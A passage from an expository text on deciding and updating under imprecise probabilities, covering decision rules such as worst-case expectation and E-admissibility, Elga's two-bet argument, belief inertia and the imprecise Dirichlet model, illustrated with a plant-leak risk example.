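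Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy by dividing an estimate's error by its width. The midpoint of "140 to 150" is 14 too low, or 1.4 times the width, while the midpoint of "50 to 300" is 16 too high, or only 0.06 times the width. The wide range is far more accurate by this measure, so the respondents must have valued informativeness highly. Their preference for the narrow range need not be a mistake, since it also gets the better interval score if both are 90% ranges. But a wrong answer about the United Nations harms nobody, and people might choose differently if an error meant building a flood wall too low.

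Experts who expect this reaction may narrow their ranges to suit their audience. Yaniv and Foster (1997) gave 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of 43 or 44 people. One group answered as if chatting with a friend, using whatever precision felt comfortable, and their ranges contained the correct answer 55% of the time. Another group gave ranges they were 95% sure of, which contained the answer 43% of the time. The third gave a best guess with a margin of error, and their ranges contained the answer 45% of the time. Asking for 95% confidence did not produce significantly wider ranges than the other methods. The typical person in the 95% group would have needed ranges 17 times wider to be right 95% of the time.

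In all three groups, people who gave a wider range for a question still tended to make a larger error on it, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. A reader could therefore use a range's width to judge the likely size of the error, but could not trust the stated 95%.

The blog post *the case for overconfidence is overstated* defends such narrow ranges as a sensible way to be informative. A dinner guest, for example, says "5:30ish" rather than "between 5 and 8". One reader objected that people are only being asked to widen their ranges when a researcher specifically requests 90%, not to use 90% ranges in daily life. The objection is a good one when the range goes into a risk model, because Ines's calculation treats the engineers' limits as real limits. Paying people for better ranges is not a simple remedy because, as Kevin Dorst commented, rewarding ranges that contain the answer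 encourages people to widen them, while rewarding narrow ranges too strongly makes people narrow them too much. He suspects a link with the 2012 theorem but is not sure.

Giving a range seems to reduce public trust less than experts might fear. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including a preregistered replication with a national sample and an experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty in words or numbers. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. The facts were ordinary published statistics, so the results are weak evidence of how people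 would react to a range as wide as Ines's.

People may also give too narrow a range because they have no better way to answer. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let respondents choose how precise to be. Those who knew too little to give an answer that was both informative and likely to be right often gave one more precise than their own confidence justified. When "don't know" was available, people could use it to avoid the conflict between being informative and being right.

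The plant's engineers might also have answered "don't know" about the valve if Ines had offered them the option. She would then have had to use a vacuous range for that probability, from 0 to 1. The result would still not be vacuous, because the other two steps would each have a probability between 0.001 and 0.1, which would put the probability of a leak between 0 and 1 in 100.

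## Choosing an action when the bounds are wide

Suppose a leak at the plant would cost $100 million, and an automatic shut-off device that is sure to prevent one costs $3,000 a year. If the owners value money in proportion to its amount, the device is worth buying when the expected loss without it is above $3,000. This happens when the yearly probability of a leak is above

$3,000 / $100,000,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁵,

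or about 1 in 33,000, which is the action threshold.

Ines's range for the probability, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³, puts the expected loss between 10 cents and $100,000 a year. Tom's answer depends on the distributions he gives the three inputs. He would buy the device if he used uniform distributions, which give an expected loss of about $12,900, but not if he used independent log-uniform ones, which give about $990.

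Ines and Tom agree at some prices. Neither would buy a device for $200,000, or 2 × 10⁻³ of the loss, because that is more than any expected loss in Ines's range. Both would buy one for 1 cent, or 10⁻¹⁰ of the loss, because it would be worth buying at every probability in the range. Ines can decide from the range alone whenever the price is below 10 cents or above $100,000. At prices in between, she needs a rule for choosing between options whose expected results are ranges.

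### Rules that pick one option

The worst-case expectation rule, or Γ-maximin, compares options by their worst expected result over the credal set. With the device, the plant pays $3,000 whatever the probability of a leak. Without it, the worst expected loss is $100,000. Ines would therefore buy the device at any price up to $100,000.

An option's regret is how much more it costs than the option that would have been best, and the minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the probability of a leak is 10⁻⁹, buying the device wastes almost $3,000. If it is 10⁻³, going without the device costs $97,000 more than buying it. Ines would therefore again buy. At a price of $50,000 the two regrets would be about equal, and above that she would go without.

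The weighted lower-upper rule, also called Hurwicz's criterion, takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected results. If Ines gives the worst a weight of w and the best a weight of 1 − w, her weighted expected loss without the device is almost exactly w × $100,000. She would buy the device if w were above 3%. Under Γ-maximax, which gives all the weight to the best result, she would go without it.

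### Rules that can leave both options open

Three other rules only discard options and may leave several to choose from. Interval dominance discards an option if its best expected result is worse than another option's worst expected result. Maximality discards an option if some other option has a better expected result under every distribution in the credal set. E-admissibility, which Levi proposed, keeps an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set.

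If the device costs $3,000, none of these rules eliminates either option, because buying it is better if the probability of a leak is 10⁻³ and worse if it is 10⁻⁹.

| Method | Choice at $3,000 | Buys at prices up to |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform inputs | buy | $12,900 |
| Independent log-uniform inputs | do not buy | $990 |
| Worst-case expectation | buy | $100,000 |
| Minimax regret | buy | $50,000 |
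| Weighted lower-upper | buy if w is above 3% | w × $100,000 |
| Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility | both options open | 10 cents (both options open from there to $100,000) |

The rules in the last row can give different answers when there are more options. Suppose a free software update would halve the probability of a leak. The expected loss with the update is between 5 cents and $50,000, which overlaps with the range for doing nothing, so interval dominance keeps both options. But the update halves the expected loss whatever the probability is, so maximality rules out doing nothing.

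Now suppose that, instead of the update, the plant could spend $2,000 a year on a better valve that halves the probability of a leak. The valve is better than doing nothing if the original probability is above 4 × 10⁻⁵, and better than the shut-off device if it is below 2 × 10⁻⁵. No probability meets both conditions, so the valve is never the best option and E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality keeps it, because neither of the other options is better than the valve at every probability.

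*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares most of these rules and shows with a numerical example that they can lead to different decisions. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, points out that they also answer different questions. He thinks the worst-case rule suits a regulator who needs a conclusion that holds under every distribution compatible with the evidence, but warns that it can be very cautious when the set is broad. He advises analysts to choose the rule before they see the results. Otherwise an engineer who wants the device could adopt the worst-case rule and an accountant who doesn't could adopt Γ-maximax, with both citing the same range.

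A result of "both options open" can still be useful. The owners learn from it that the evidence about leaks does not settle which option to choose, and they can then decide on other grounds, such as how hard the device is to maintain. But if they have no other grounds, whoever decides will in practice be adding a judgement that the range does not include.

### Does only the upper end matter?

A common objection to the worst-case rule is that it depends only on the upper end of the range. Ines would pay up to $100,000 for the device whether her range ran from 10⁻⁹ to 0.001 or from 0.0009 to 0.001, so her work on the lower end makes no difference to her decision.

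The upper limit is also a guess. When the engineers allowed that each step's limit might be 0.3 instead of 0.1, Ines's upper limit for a leak rose to 1 in 37, at which she would pay up to $2.7 million for the device. With vacuous bounds she would pay up to $100 million, as if the leak were certain. The rule then becomes the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which considers only the worst outcome. An assessor who knows less will therefore spend more on prevention, up to the full loss.

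In this decision, Ines's worst-case rule leads to the same choices as a single probability of 1 in 1,000, and minimax regret leads to the same choices as 1 in 2,000. The weighted rule works like a probability of about w in 1,000. Tom could therefore take his objection further and say that Ines has chosen a probability too, and that she thought less about valves in choosing hers than he did in choosing his.

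This is correct for the device but not in general. With Ellsberg's urn, a person following the worst-case rule would pay nothing for a bet on blue and at most 1/3 for a bet on "not blue", and no single distribution produces both prices. The rule is a consistent form of caution. Whether that caution is reasonable depends mostly on where the upper limit comes from.

Caution can have little downside when the bounds come from data. Martin (2021), in *Inferential models and the decision-theoretic implications of the validity property*, studies ranking actions by their upper expected loss when the bounds come from a reliable statistical method. He proves that an action will rarely look good to the person using the bounds and bad to someone who has partial knowledge of the truth. For certain well-structured models, he also shows that the action with the smallest upper expected loss is the best action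 under a familiar single distribution, so the bounds lead to the same decision despite being more cautious than the distribution.

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) report similar experimental results in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. They apply the worst-case expectation rule to programs that classify cases, such as patients, and ignore losses below a threshold so that the rule focuses on severe mistakes. Their program builds a credal set for each case, which is smaller when the training data contain more similar cases. In tests on classification, on data unlike the training data, and on programs that learn by trial and error, the method avoided catastrophic decisions and reduced average performance only slightly.

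The plant has no such data. Its upper limit is what three engineers were willing to say, so neither result applies. In a case like this, Ines would do better to report the leak probability at which the decision changes than to apply the worst-case rule and report only "buy". The owners can then see that the device is worth $3,000 only if they take seriously a leak probability above 1 in 33,000, and they can ask the engineers about that figure.

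### When the precaution is dangerous too

The worst-case rule does not always favour precautions. It favoured the device only because the device had no risks of its own. Suppose a sudden shut-off can burst a pipe, which would also cost $100 million, and the engineers again put the yearly probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³. The worst expected cost of buying the device is now $3,000 + $100,000 = $103,000, compared with $100,000 for going without, so Ines would no longer buy it under the worst-case rule.

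If the engineers lowered the upper limit for a burst pipe from 0.001 to 0.0009, the worst expected cost of buying would fall to $93,000 and she would again choose to buy. The decision depends on a small difference between two guessed limits. Minimax regret has the same problem. With equal ranges, the largest regret is about $103,000 for buying and $97,000 for going without, and the same change in the limit reverses their order.

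The two ranges may also omit what the engineers know about how the probabilities compare. If the pipe is the weakest part of the plant, they may know that a burst is at least as likely as a leak without knowing either probability. The device then adds at least as much risk as it removes, and it costs $3,000. Going without it is better under every distribution in the credal set, so maximality rules out the device even though the two ranges are identical. Ines can use this knowledge only if she keeps the set of joint distributions, not just a range for each accident.

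This situation is common, and satellite operators face it whenever they consider a manoeuvre. Appealing to the worst case in such cases gives no general reason to act, because every option has a worst case.

### Elga's two bets

So far Ines has faced one decision at a time. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that no rule for deciding with imprecise probabilities gives acceptable results over a series of decisions, and that perfectly rational people must therefore have precise probabilities.

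He imagines two bets on a statement H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Someone offers you bet A and, as soon as you have decided whether to take it, offers you bet B. You know in advance that both are coming, your opinion about H does not change in between, and you care only about money and value every dollar equally.

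Accepting both bets wins $5 whether or not it rains. You need not accept both, since a person who is nearly sure of rain would do better with bet B alone. But refusing both wins nothing, which is always worse than accepting both. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person would accept at least one.

A person with a precise probability x for H always does. Bet A has an expected value of

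−10x + 15(1 − x) = 15 − 25x,

which is positive if x is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25x − 10, which is positive if x is above 0.4. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions.

Now suppose the probability of H is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A's expected value is then between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B's is between −$7.50 and $10. Refusing A is best if the probability is 0.8, and refusing B is best if it is 0.1, so under E-admissibility, applied to each bet separately, you may refuse both.

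The same thing could happen at the plant. Suppose an insurer offers to cover the plant's loss from a leak for $3,000. A neighbouring firm, which would also lose $100 million in a leak, then offers the plant $4,000 to cover the neighbour's loss. One manager turns down the insurer because a leak may be extremely unlikely, and another turns down the neighbour because a leak may be fairly likely. Each refusal is best under some distribution in Ines's set, but by refusing both offers the company gives up a guaranteed gain of $1,000.

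### The rules Elga rejects

Elga thinks rules that permit both refusals are too loose, including those of Levi, Walley and Good. Levi knew that his rule permitted both and accepted this, since he saw no duty to choose by the same distribution every time. Elga has no further argument against someone who finds the double refusal reasonable, and only asks the reader to picture a person who does it.

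A strict rule such as the midpoint rule would avoid the problem. Under this rule, someone with a range from 10% to 80% bets as if the probability were 45%. Elga objects that this makes imprecise probabilities pointless. If the evidence is too poor to justify a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too poor to require someone to value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) adds that the midpoint rule is even worse than he had thought, because the philosopher Sarah Moss had found a case in which someone who follows it bets in a way that no precise probabilities could explain.

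An adequate rule must forbid refusing both bets but still allow a person to refuse bet B when it is the only one on offer. Elga considers three candidates.

Under the narrowing proposal, making a choice narrows a person's probability range. Someone who refuses bet A would then have a range from 60% to 80%, and so would accept bet B. Elga replies that choices are not evidence. If the proposal were right, a person who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.

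The planning proposal leaves beliefs unchanged. It requires anyone who refuses bet A to plan to accept bet B, and then to do so. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. She is considering bet B, in one case after refusing bet A and in another without ever having been offered it. Accepting bet B would have exactly the same consequences in both cases, so he thinks rationality cannot require her to accept it in one and allow her to refuse it in the other. If breaking a plan does not bother her, he sees no more reason for a rule against it than for a rule against breaking mirrors.

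Under the sequence proposal, refusing bet A and refusing bet B can each be rational, but refusing both is not. Elga again uses Sally's case to object. If she has already refused bet A, she can avoid an irrational sequence only by accepting bet B, even though bet B offers her the same payoffs as it would have on its own.

This objection is less convincing for an organisation than for Sally. A company can have good reasons to hold its managers to a plan, because nobody could coordinate them otherwise. Elga acknowledges that some philosophers, called resolute choice theorists, think rationality can require even an individual to follow a plan.

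### Looking ahead

Elga originally counted the worst-case expectation rule among those that allow a double refusal. He withdrew this claim in his errata after the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and others pointed out that a person can look ahead. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule in the same way in *Unsharp sharpness*.

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the calculation for a range from 0.1 to 0.8, starting with the last decision:

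| | Worst expected value of accepting B | Worst expected value of refusing B |
|---|---|---|
| **After accepting A** | $5 | −$5 |
| **After refusing A** | −$7.50 | $0 |

Someone who follows the rule will accept bet B after accepting bet A, and refuse it after refusing A. If they know this at the start, their choice about bet A is a choice between a certain $5 and nothing, so they accept both bets. Sally's example does not count against this rule, because bet B removes a risk once she holds bet A but would create one on its own.

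Mahtani doubts that real people with imprecise probabilities can look ahead like this. She compares them to someone who must say whether a large jar contains at least 150 sweets. They will answer, but they could easily have given the opposite answer and could not have predicted which they would give. She thinks people with imprecise probabilities bet in the same arbitrary way over a wide range of prices, and that this is the main sign of imprecision. So a good rule must allow unstable choices but forbid refusing both bets. The worst-case rule fails the first requirement and E-admissibility fails the second. Mahtani thinks the planning and sequence proposals might meet both, if someone could answer Elga's objections to them.

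Her point is weaker for public risk assessment. A regulator that publishes its rule and its range can predict its own later decisions, because its officials have to follow the rule.

Elga notes in his errata that a person who looks ahead while following the worst-case rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, which a precise Bayesian would never do in such a case.

### Permitted and required losses

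In 2014 the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele gave Elga a different reply. *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2019) describes their view as being that a theory may permit a sequence of choices that leads to a sure loss, but should not require one. E-admissibility allows you to refuse both bets, but it also allows you to accept both, so it doesn't force you to give up the $5.

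They also argue that Elga's reasoning would prove too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they note that a similar argument could show that no two goods are ever incomparable. For example, someone who can't rank a career in music against one in law might reasonably switch from music to law, and later from law to a slightly worse job in music. Each switch was allowed, yet they have ended up with a worse job in music than the one they left. Few people would conclude from this that everyone must be able to rank all careers precisely.

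The reply succeeds against Elga's claim that imprecise beliefs are irrational. It is less helpful to someone who wants advice, because a rule that allows the plant to forgo a certain $1,000 omits something the managers would want to know. The managers can avoid this loss by considering the two offers together. Accepting both leaves the company $1,000 better off than refusing both, whatever the probability of a leak, so maximality and E-admissibility both rule out refusing both. The difficulty remains when offers arrive one at a time and nobody knows what will come next, but refusing both is then much easier to excuse.

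### Newer rules and Ellsberg's urn

Other philosophers have proposed rules that forbid refusing both bets. Moss suggests that a person identifies with one distribution in the set, acts on it, and rarely switches to another. Susanna Rinard treats an act as clearly permissible only if it is permissible under every distribution in the set, and notes that refusing both bets is permissible under none of them. Rohan Sud proposes avoiding any act in a sequence of acts that is best under no distribution.

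Bradley's 2019 paper tests these rules on Ellsberg's urn. You first choose between betting on red and betting on blue. Then, for a separate draw from the same urn, you choose between betting on "not blue" and betting on "not red". Many people choose red and then "not red" because they know these bets have exactly a 1/3 and a 2/3 chance of winning.

Strictly preferring red to blue requires red to be more likely than blue, while strictly preferring "not red" to "not blue" requires blue to be more likely than red, so no precise probabilities can explain both preferences. The three new rules cannot support the pair either. They prevent a double refusal in Elga's example by requiring, in one way or another, that a single distribution support the whole sequence of choices, and no single distribution supports both of these preferences.

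The worst-case rule supports both choices. The lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for red against 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" against 1/3 for "not blue". Combined with foresight, the rule therefore handles both Elga's bets and Ellsberg's urn. Bradley is still not satisfied with it, because it ranks every pair of options. If one purpose of imprecise probabilities is to let people suspend judgement between options, a rule that never allows this fails to serve that purpose. He concludes that it is still unclear what would count as success for a decision theory of this kind.

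A precise Bayesian who regards the Ellsberg choices as a mistake will not accept the urn as a test. Bradley replies that advocates of bounds can hardly ignore the test, since many of them use the urn to argue for imprecise probabilities.

In July 2026, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum endorsed Elga's conclusion and took its title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, from his paper. The writer used that conclusion to set aside an argument, based on imprecise probabilities, that an impartial altruist is never justified in preferring one action to another. Elga's argument gives only limited support for this, because by his own later account his objection does not apply to the worst-case rule, which does recommend some actions over others.

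### Ranges graded by confidence

All the rules above take the credal set as given. Ines has one range, and she uses it whether the decision is about a $3 warning sign or closing the plant. The philosopher Brian Hill has proposed using several ranges, one inside another, with wider ranges for decisions where more is at stake.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already reports something of this kind. Its 2013 report gave a range for the warming that would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The authors had high confidence that it was likely to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, but only medium confidence that it was very unlikely to exceed 6°C. The panel did not explain how anyone should use the two kinds of statement together. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, took up that question in 2017. (This is Richard Bradley, not Seamus.)

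In their illustration, a team of experts sorts the possible distributions for the warming into four tiers, from the most plausible to those that the research has more or less ruled out. The smallest credal set contains only the top tier, and each larger set adds the next tier down, until all four are included. A statement that holds throughout a larger set deserves more confidence but is usually less precise. The decision-maker judges how much is at stake, uses the set that corresponds to those stakes, and applies a rule such as worst-case expectation.

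Suppose the plant's engineers give three ranges for the probability of each step:

| Confidence | Each step | Probability of a leak | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.005 to 0.02 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ | $12.50 to $800 |
| Medium | 0.002 to 0.05 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 80 cents to $12,500 |
| High | 0.001 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ | 10 cents to $100,000 |

If the owners need only low confidence, every expected loss is below $3,000, and under every rule they should not buy the device. If they need medium or high confidence, the range includes expected losses above and below $3,000, and under the worst-case rule they should buy it.

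This partly answers the complaint that worst-case rules follow the upper end, because the upper end now depends on the stakes. People making cheap, reversible decisions no longer have to guard against every possibility the engineers cannot exclude. The table also shows the owners how sure they can be that the device is a waste of money, which Ines's single range does not.

But the size of the possible loss now matters in a way it does not for Tom. Suppose a leak at a much smaller plant would cost $100,000 and a device there costs $3 a year, so the threshold is again 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the owners use the low-confidence range for this plant and the high-confidence range for the large one, they will buy only the large plant's device, although the evidence and the ratio of cost to loss are the same. Tom could reach the same result without changing his beliefs if a $100 million loss would ruin the company,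 because he would then count it as more than a thousand times as bad as a $100,000 loss.

The results can also depend on whether a company makes its decisions separately or together. A company with 1,000 of these small plants might treat each device as a minor purchase and buy none. If it decided for all the plants at once, it would compare $3,000 with possible losses of $100 million, so it would use the widest range and buy them all. This resembles Elga's problem because a series of separately reasonable choices differs from the choice the company would make for all the plants together.

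### Who sets the grades?

The method divides the work between experts and decision-makers. The engineers decide which distributions belong in each tier, and the owners decide how much confidence they need. This is attractive because the engineers do not have to decide how cautious the company should be, and the owners do not need technical knowledge of valves.

Both judgements are hard to make. Nau, whose weighted bounds form a similar nest of ranges, noted that earlier proposals had failed at this step. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin attached a measure of reliability to each distribution but declined to describe how to determine it. Freeling admitted that after many months of work on graded probabilities, he still could not write down a curve that accurately described one. Nau's weights avoid this problem because they are based on betting stakes, but an engineer who cannot say whether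 the valve's probability is below 0.05 may find it no easier to say how much to bet on it.

Different people may also mean different things by the same grade. If one team of engineers uses "medium confidence" where another would use "high", the owners will apply a stricter standard to one plant than to the other without knowing it. In 2018 Helgeson, Bradley and Hill proposed making the IPCC's language of confidence and likelihood more systematic, partly to make findings more consistent with each other. A published comment recommended against adopting the proposal, and Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) replied in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* that this recommendation rests on two misunderstandings.

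The decision can depend on the level of confidence that the owners require. At the plant, requiring low confidence means going without the device, and requiring medium confidence means buying it. The engineers' evidence does not show which level is right for a loss of $100 million. Owners who saw the table first could pick the level that gave the answer they wanted, so Iskandar's advice to fix the rule in advance applies here too. If a leak would harm the plant's neighbours, the owners may see the decision as minor while the neighbours see it as very serious, which is a reason for a public authority to set the level.

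## Whether new evidence narrows the bounds

Owners who cannot decide from a range spanning six orders of magnitude may want to test the valve first. The tests will help only if they narrow the range. Whether they do depends on which distributions the assessor started with and how she updates them.

### Updating every member of the set

The usual method, robust Bayesian analysis, is to update every member of the credal set by Bayes' rule and report the extremes. The engineers put the chance of a bad batch between 5% and 20%, and a valve from a bad batch is a hundred times as likely to stick as one from a good batch. When the valve sticks, Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds of a bad batch by 100 for every member of the set. Odds of 1 to 19 become 100 to 19, and odds of 1 to 4 become 100 to 4, so the range narrows to 84% to 96%. If the valve sticks again, the range narrows to 99.81% to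 99.96%.

Nothing like this happens if the engineers will say nothing at all about the batch, so that its probability starts anywhere from 0 to 1. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, prove that under this rule such a range stays where it is. Let A be a statement whose probability ranges from 0 to 1 over the set, and let E be evidence to which every member gives a probability of at least c, where c is above zero. Then for every member P,

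P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E) ≤ P(A) / c.

Some members give A a probability as close to 0 as we like before the evidence, and therefore also after it. By the same argument applied to "not A", other members still give A a probability as close to 1 as we like. The range therefore still runs from 0 to 1.

For the valve, c is 0.001, because even a good valve sticks that often. If the valve stuck ten times in a row, c would be tiny but still positive, so the engineers' range for the bad batch would not change.

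### Belief inertia

Philosophers call it belief inertia when new evidence fails to narrow the bounds. Rinard (2013) gives an example in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, using an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly one in ten is. Someone whose probability for "all green" ranges from 0 to 1 draws four billion marbles, putting each one back, and the range is still 0 to 1 even though every marble drawn was green.

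Leaving out the two endpoints does not let the evidence narrow the bounds. Each green draw multiplies the odds of "all green" by 10, so after ten draws a member of the set that started at 1 in 10 billion reaches 50%, while one that started at 1 in 10 trillion reaches only 0.1%. Every member's probability rises, but after any number of draws the set still has members close to 0, so the lower bound stays at 0.

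Rinard concludes that 0 to 1 was the wrong starting range. She compares an urn that certainly contains only green marbles with one you know nothing about. You should be more confident of drawing green from the first, so no probability function in your set should assign a probability of 1 to drawing green from the second. The same comparison using an urn of a million marbles, all but one of them green, rules out every probability above 0.999999. She admits that any exact cut-off would be arbitrary.

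Joyce accepts inertia in such cases. He thinks that someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias also knows nothing about how the results of tossing it should change their opinion. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, replies that the problem cannot be confined to coins of unknown bias. Joyce wants the credal set to include every distribution compatible with the evidence. Before any evidence comes in, the probability of almost every statement about the world therefore ranges from 0 to 1, and afterwards only evidence that logically proves or refutes a statement can change its range. Someone who starts this way cannot learn from a coin's shape that it is fair, because the inference requires some physics, and her probability for the physics also ranges from 0 to 1. She cannot defer to an expert either, because her probability that the person is an expert has the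 same range.

Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds that inertia can make a person's beliefs depend on whether they thought of a possibility before or after receiving the evidence.

Ines is vulnerable to this objection because she argues for bounds on the grounds that the evidence is weak. If she includes every distribution the evidence permits, she may never learn anything. If she leaves some out, Tom can say that she too has gone beyond the evidence.

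### Leaving out the stubborn members

One reply is to start from a set that is nearly vacuous but not quite. Vallinder shows that it matters what the assessor leaves out. Suppose she requires every member to start with a probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, and to keep an open mind about every possible bias. This is not enough, and a beta distribution shows why. Such a distribution has two parameters, α and β, and behaves as if its owner had already seen α heads and β tails. After h heads in n tosses, its probability for heads on the next toss is

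(α + h) / (α + β + n).

The member with α = 1,300 and β = 8,700 starts at 0.13, which the rule allows. After 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, it has risen only to 2,200 / 11,000, or 0.2. Vallinder proves that for any results and any value in the starting range, some permitted member will give that value afterwards. The range can therefore widen, but it never becomes narrower than it was at the start.

The assessor has to limit the sum α + β, which determines how much evidence it takes to shift a member's probability. His alternative, limiting the ratio of α to β, also fails because the ratio fixes only the starting probability. The set would still contain members that give their starting probability the weight of millions of imaginary tosses.

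Any such limit is an assumption about how the future resembles the past, and precise Bayesians need one too. Suppose someone tries to express ignorance by treating all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses as equally likely. After nine heads, the two sequences that remain are equally likely, so the probability of a tenth head is still 1/2. Earlier tosses can never change this person's prediction for the next one. Seamus Bradley's corresponding result for credal sets is that no set that is coherent in Walley's sense can both treat all possibilities symmetrically and be sure to become informative.

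Vallinder thinks this removes much of the advantage that advocates of bounds claim. He leaves them the weaker claim that everyone has to go beyond the evidence, but people who use bounds need not go as far. He also sees promise in attaching weights or degrees of confidence to the members of the set. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, a person could then be more confident in a range of 0.48 to 0.52 than in one of 0.6 to 1, even if the outermost range had not changed. The nested ranges that Hill proposed for decisions would allow this. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, looks for an answer in conditions on the whole set rather than on each member.

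### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model fixes the stubbornness and leaves the starting probability open. For an event that either happens or doesn't, its credal set contains every beta distribution whose α and β add up to a chosen number s. If the event has happened n times in N trials, a member that started at probability γ now gives the next trial a probability of

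(γs + n) / (N + s).

As γ goes from 0 to 1, this value rises from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s). The upper limit is the proportion of trials with the event if we add s extra trials and the event happens in all of them, and the lower limit is the proportion if it happens in none of them. With no trials, the range is 0 to 1. With no events in 100 trials and s = 2, the range is 0 to 2/102 (about 2%).

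The range narrows even though it starts out vacuous. This is consistent with Gong and Meng's proof, which requires every member to give the evidence at least some fixed positive probability. Walley's set doesn't meet that requirement, because the closer a member's initial probability for the event is to 1, the closer to 0 is the probability it gives to 100 trials without the event. Evidence easily shifts these extreme members, whereas those in Vallinder's example were hard to shift because their priors carried the weight of thousands of imaginary tosses.

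The analyst chooses s, since the data do not determine it. Walley favoured small values such as 1 or 2. With s = 1, the upper limit after 100 trials without the event is about 1%. Precise theories have a corresponding number that governs how quickly a person jumps to conclusions, and Bradley regards it as arguably a matter of taste.

For a disaster that has never happened, the model's upper limit on the probability is roughly inversely proportional to the number of trials without one, while the lower limit stays at zero. If the owners had only records of similar plants and no estimates from the engineers, they would need 1,998 plant-years without a leak to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 1,000, the engineers' own upper limit. They would need almost 67,000 to show that the $3,000 shut-off device was a waste of money.

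Testing the steps separately is much faster. Suppose the valve has not stuck in 100 years of use at similar plants, the alarm has worked in 100 tests with the valve stuck, and operators have noticed the gauge in 100 drills with the alarm silent. The upper limit on the probability of each step is then 2/102. If the assessor's doubts about the three steps are unrelated, the upper limit for a leak is about 1 in 133,000, well below the 1 in 33,000 at which the device becomes worth buying.

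All of this depends on comparable trials. The model assumes that the order of the results carries no information. If two leaks occur in 100 years, the range for next year is about 2% to 4%, whether the leaks came in the first two years or in the last two, just after the plant raised its operating pressure. Drills are also not fully comparable to real emergencies if operators know it is a drill. When a technology is new, the assessor has to decide which older technologies' records count as trials of it. If none do, N is zero and the range is vacuous.

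### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from the assessment of safety-critical software, requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs that she is willing to defend. The analyst then considers every prior distribution that agrees with those beliefs, updates each on the test results, and reports the most pessimistic result.

Suppose Ines is at least 90% sure that the chance of failure in each trial is no more than 1 in 1,000, and makes no other judgment. Before any trials, the worst prior, meaning the one consistent with her judgment that makes failure in the next trial most likely, puts the other 10% on certain failure. The upper limit for the next trial is therefore just over 10%. After 100 trials without a failure, the upper limit is 0.14%. The worst prior is now the one that puts 90% on a chance of exactly 1 in 1,000 and 10% on a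 chance of about 1 in 90. If the chance were much higher than 1 in 90, a failure would probably have happened already, and a lower chance would raise the upper limit less.

With more trials, the result depends heavily on which belief she stated. Here are the upper limits for the next trial when no failure has occurred:

| Trials | Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | 90% sure the chance is at most 1 in 1,000 | 10% sure failure is impossible |
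|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.14% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| 10,000 | 0.020% | 0.10% | 0.011% |

The belief in the third column helps most at first, but the limit then stays at 0.10%. Ines said nothing that rules out a chance of exactly 1 in 1,000, so the worst prior keeps 90% of its weight there no matter how long the record gets. This is a mild case of belief inertia. The belief in the last column avoids it because a long run without failures keeps favouring "impossible" over every other value.

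Unlike the imprecise Dirichlet model, this method lets the assessor use engineering knowledge, such as a proof that part of the software is correct. She also has to defend only a statement or two. But the result depends on those statements, and an assessor who claims 90% confidence when less is justified gets a limit that is too low.

### Other updating rules

An assessor can also keep the vacuous starting point and change the updating rule. In ordinary updating, the upper probability of A after evidence E is the largest value of P(A and E) / P(E) that any single member of the set gives. Dempster's rule, from a related theory of evidence, divides the largest P(A and E) in the set by the largest P(E) in the set, even if they come from different members. This rule can turn a vacuous range into an informative one.

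Gong and Meng illustrate the drawback with an old puzzle. Three prisoners await execution, and the authorities have chosen one at random for parole. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully names B. If A is to be paroled, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows how he would choose. Ordinary updating gives A a probability of parole between 0 and 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, which amounts to assuming that the guard names B whenever he can. If he had named C, the rule would also have given 1/2, but by assuming that he names C whenever he can.

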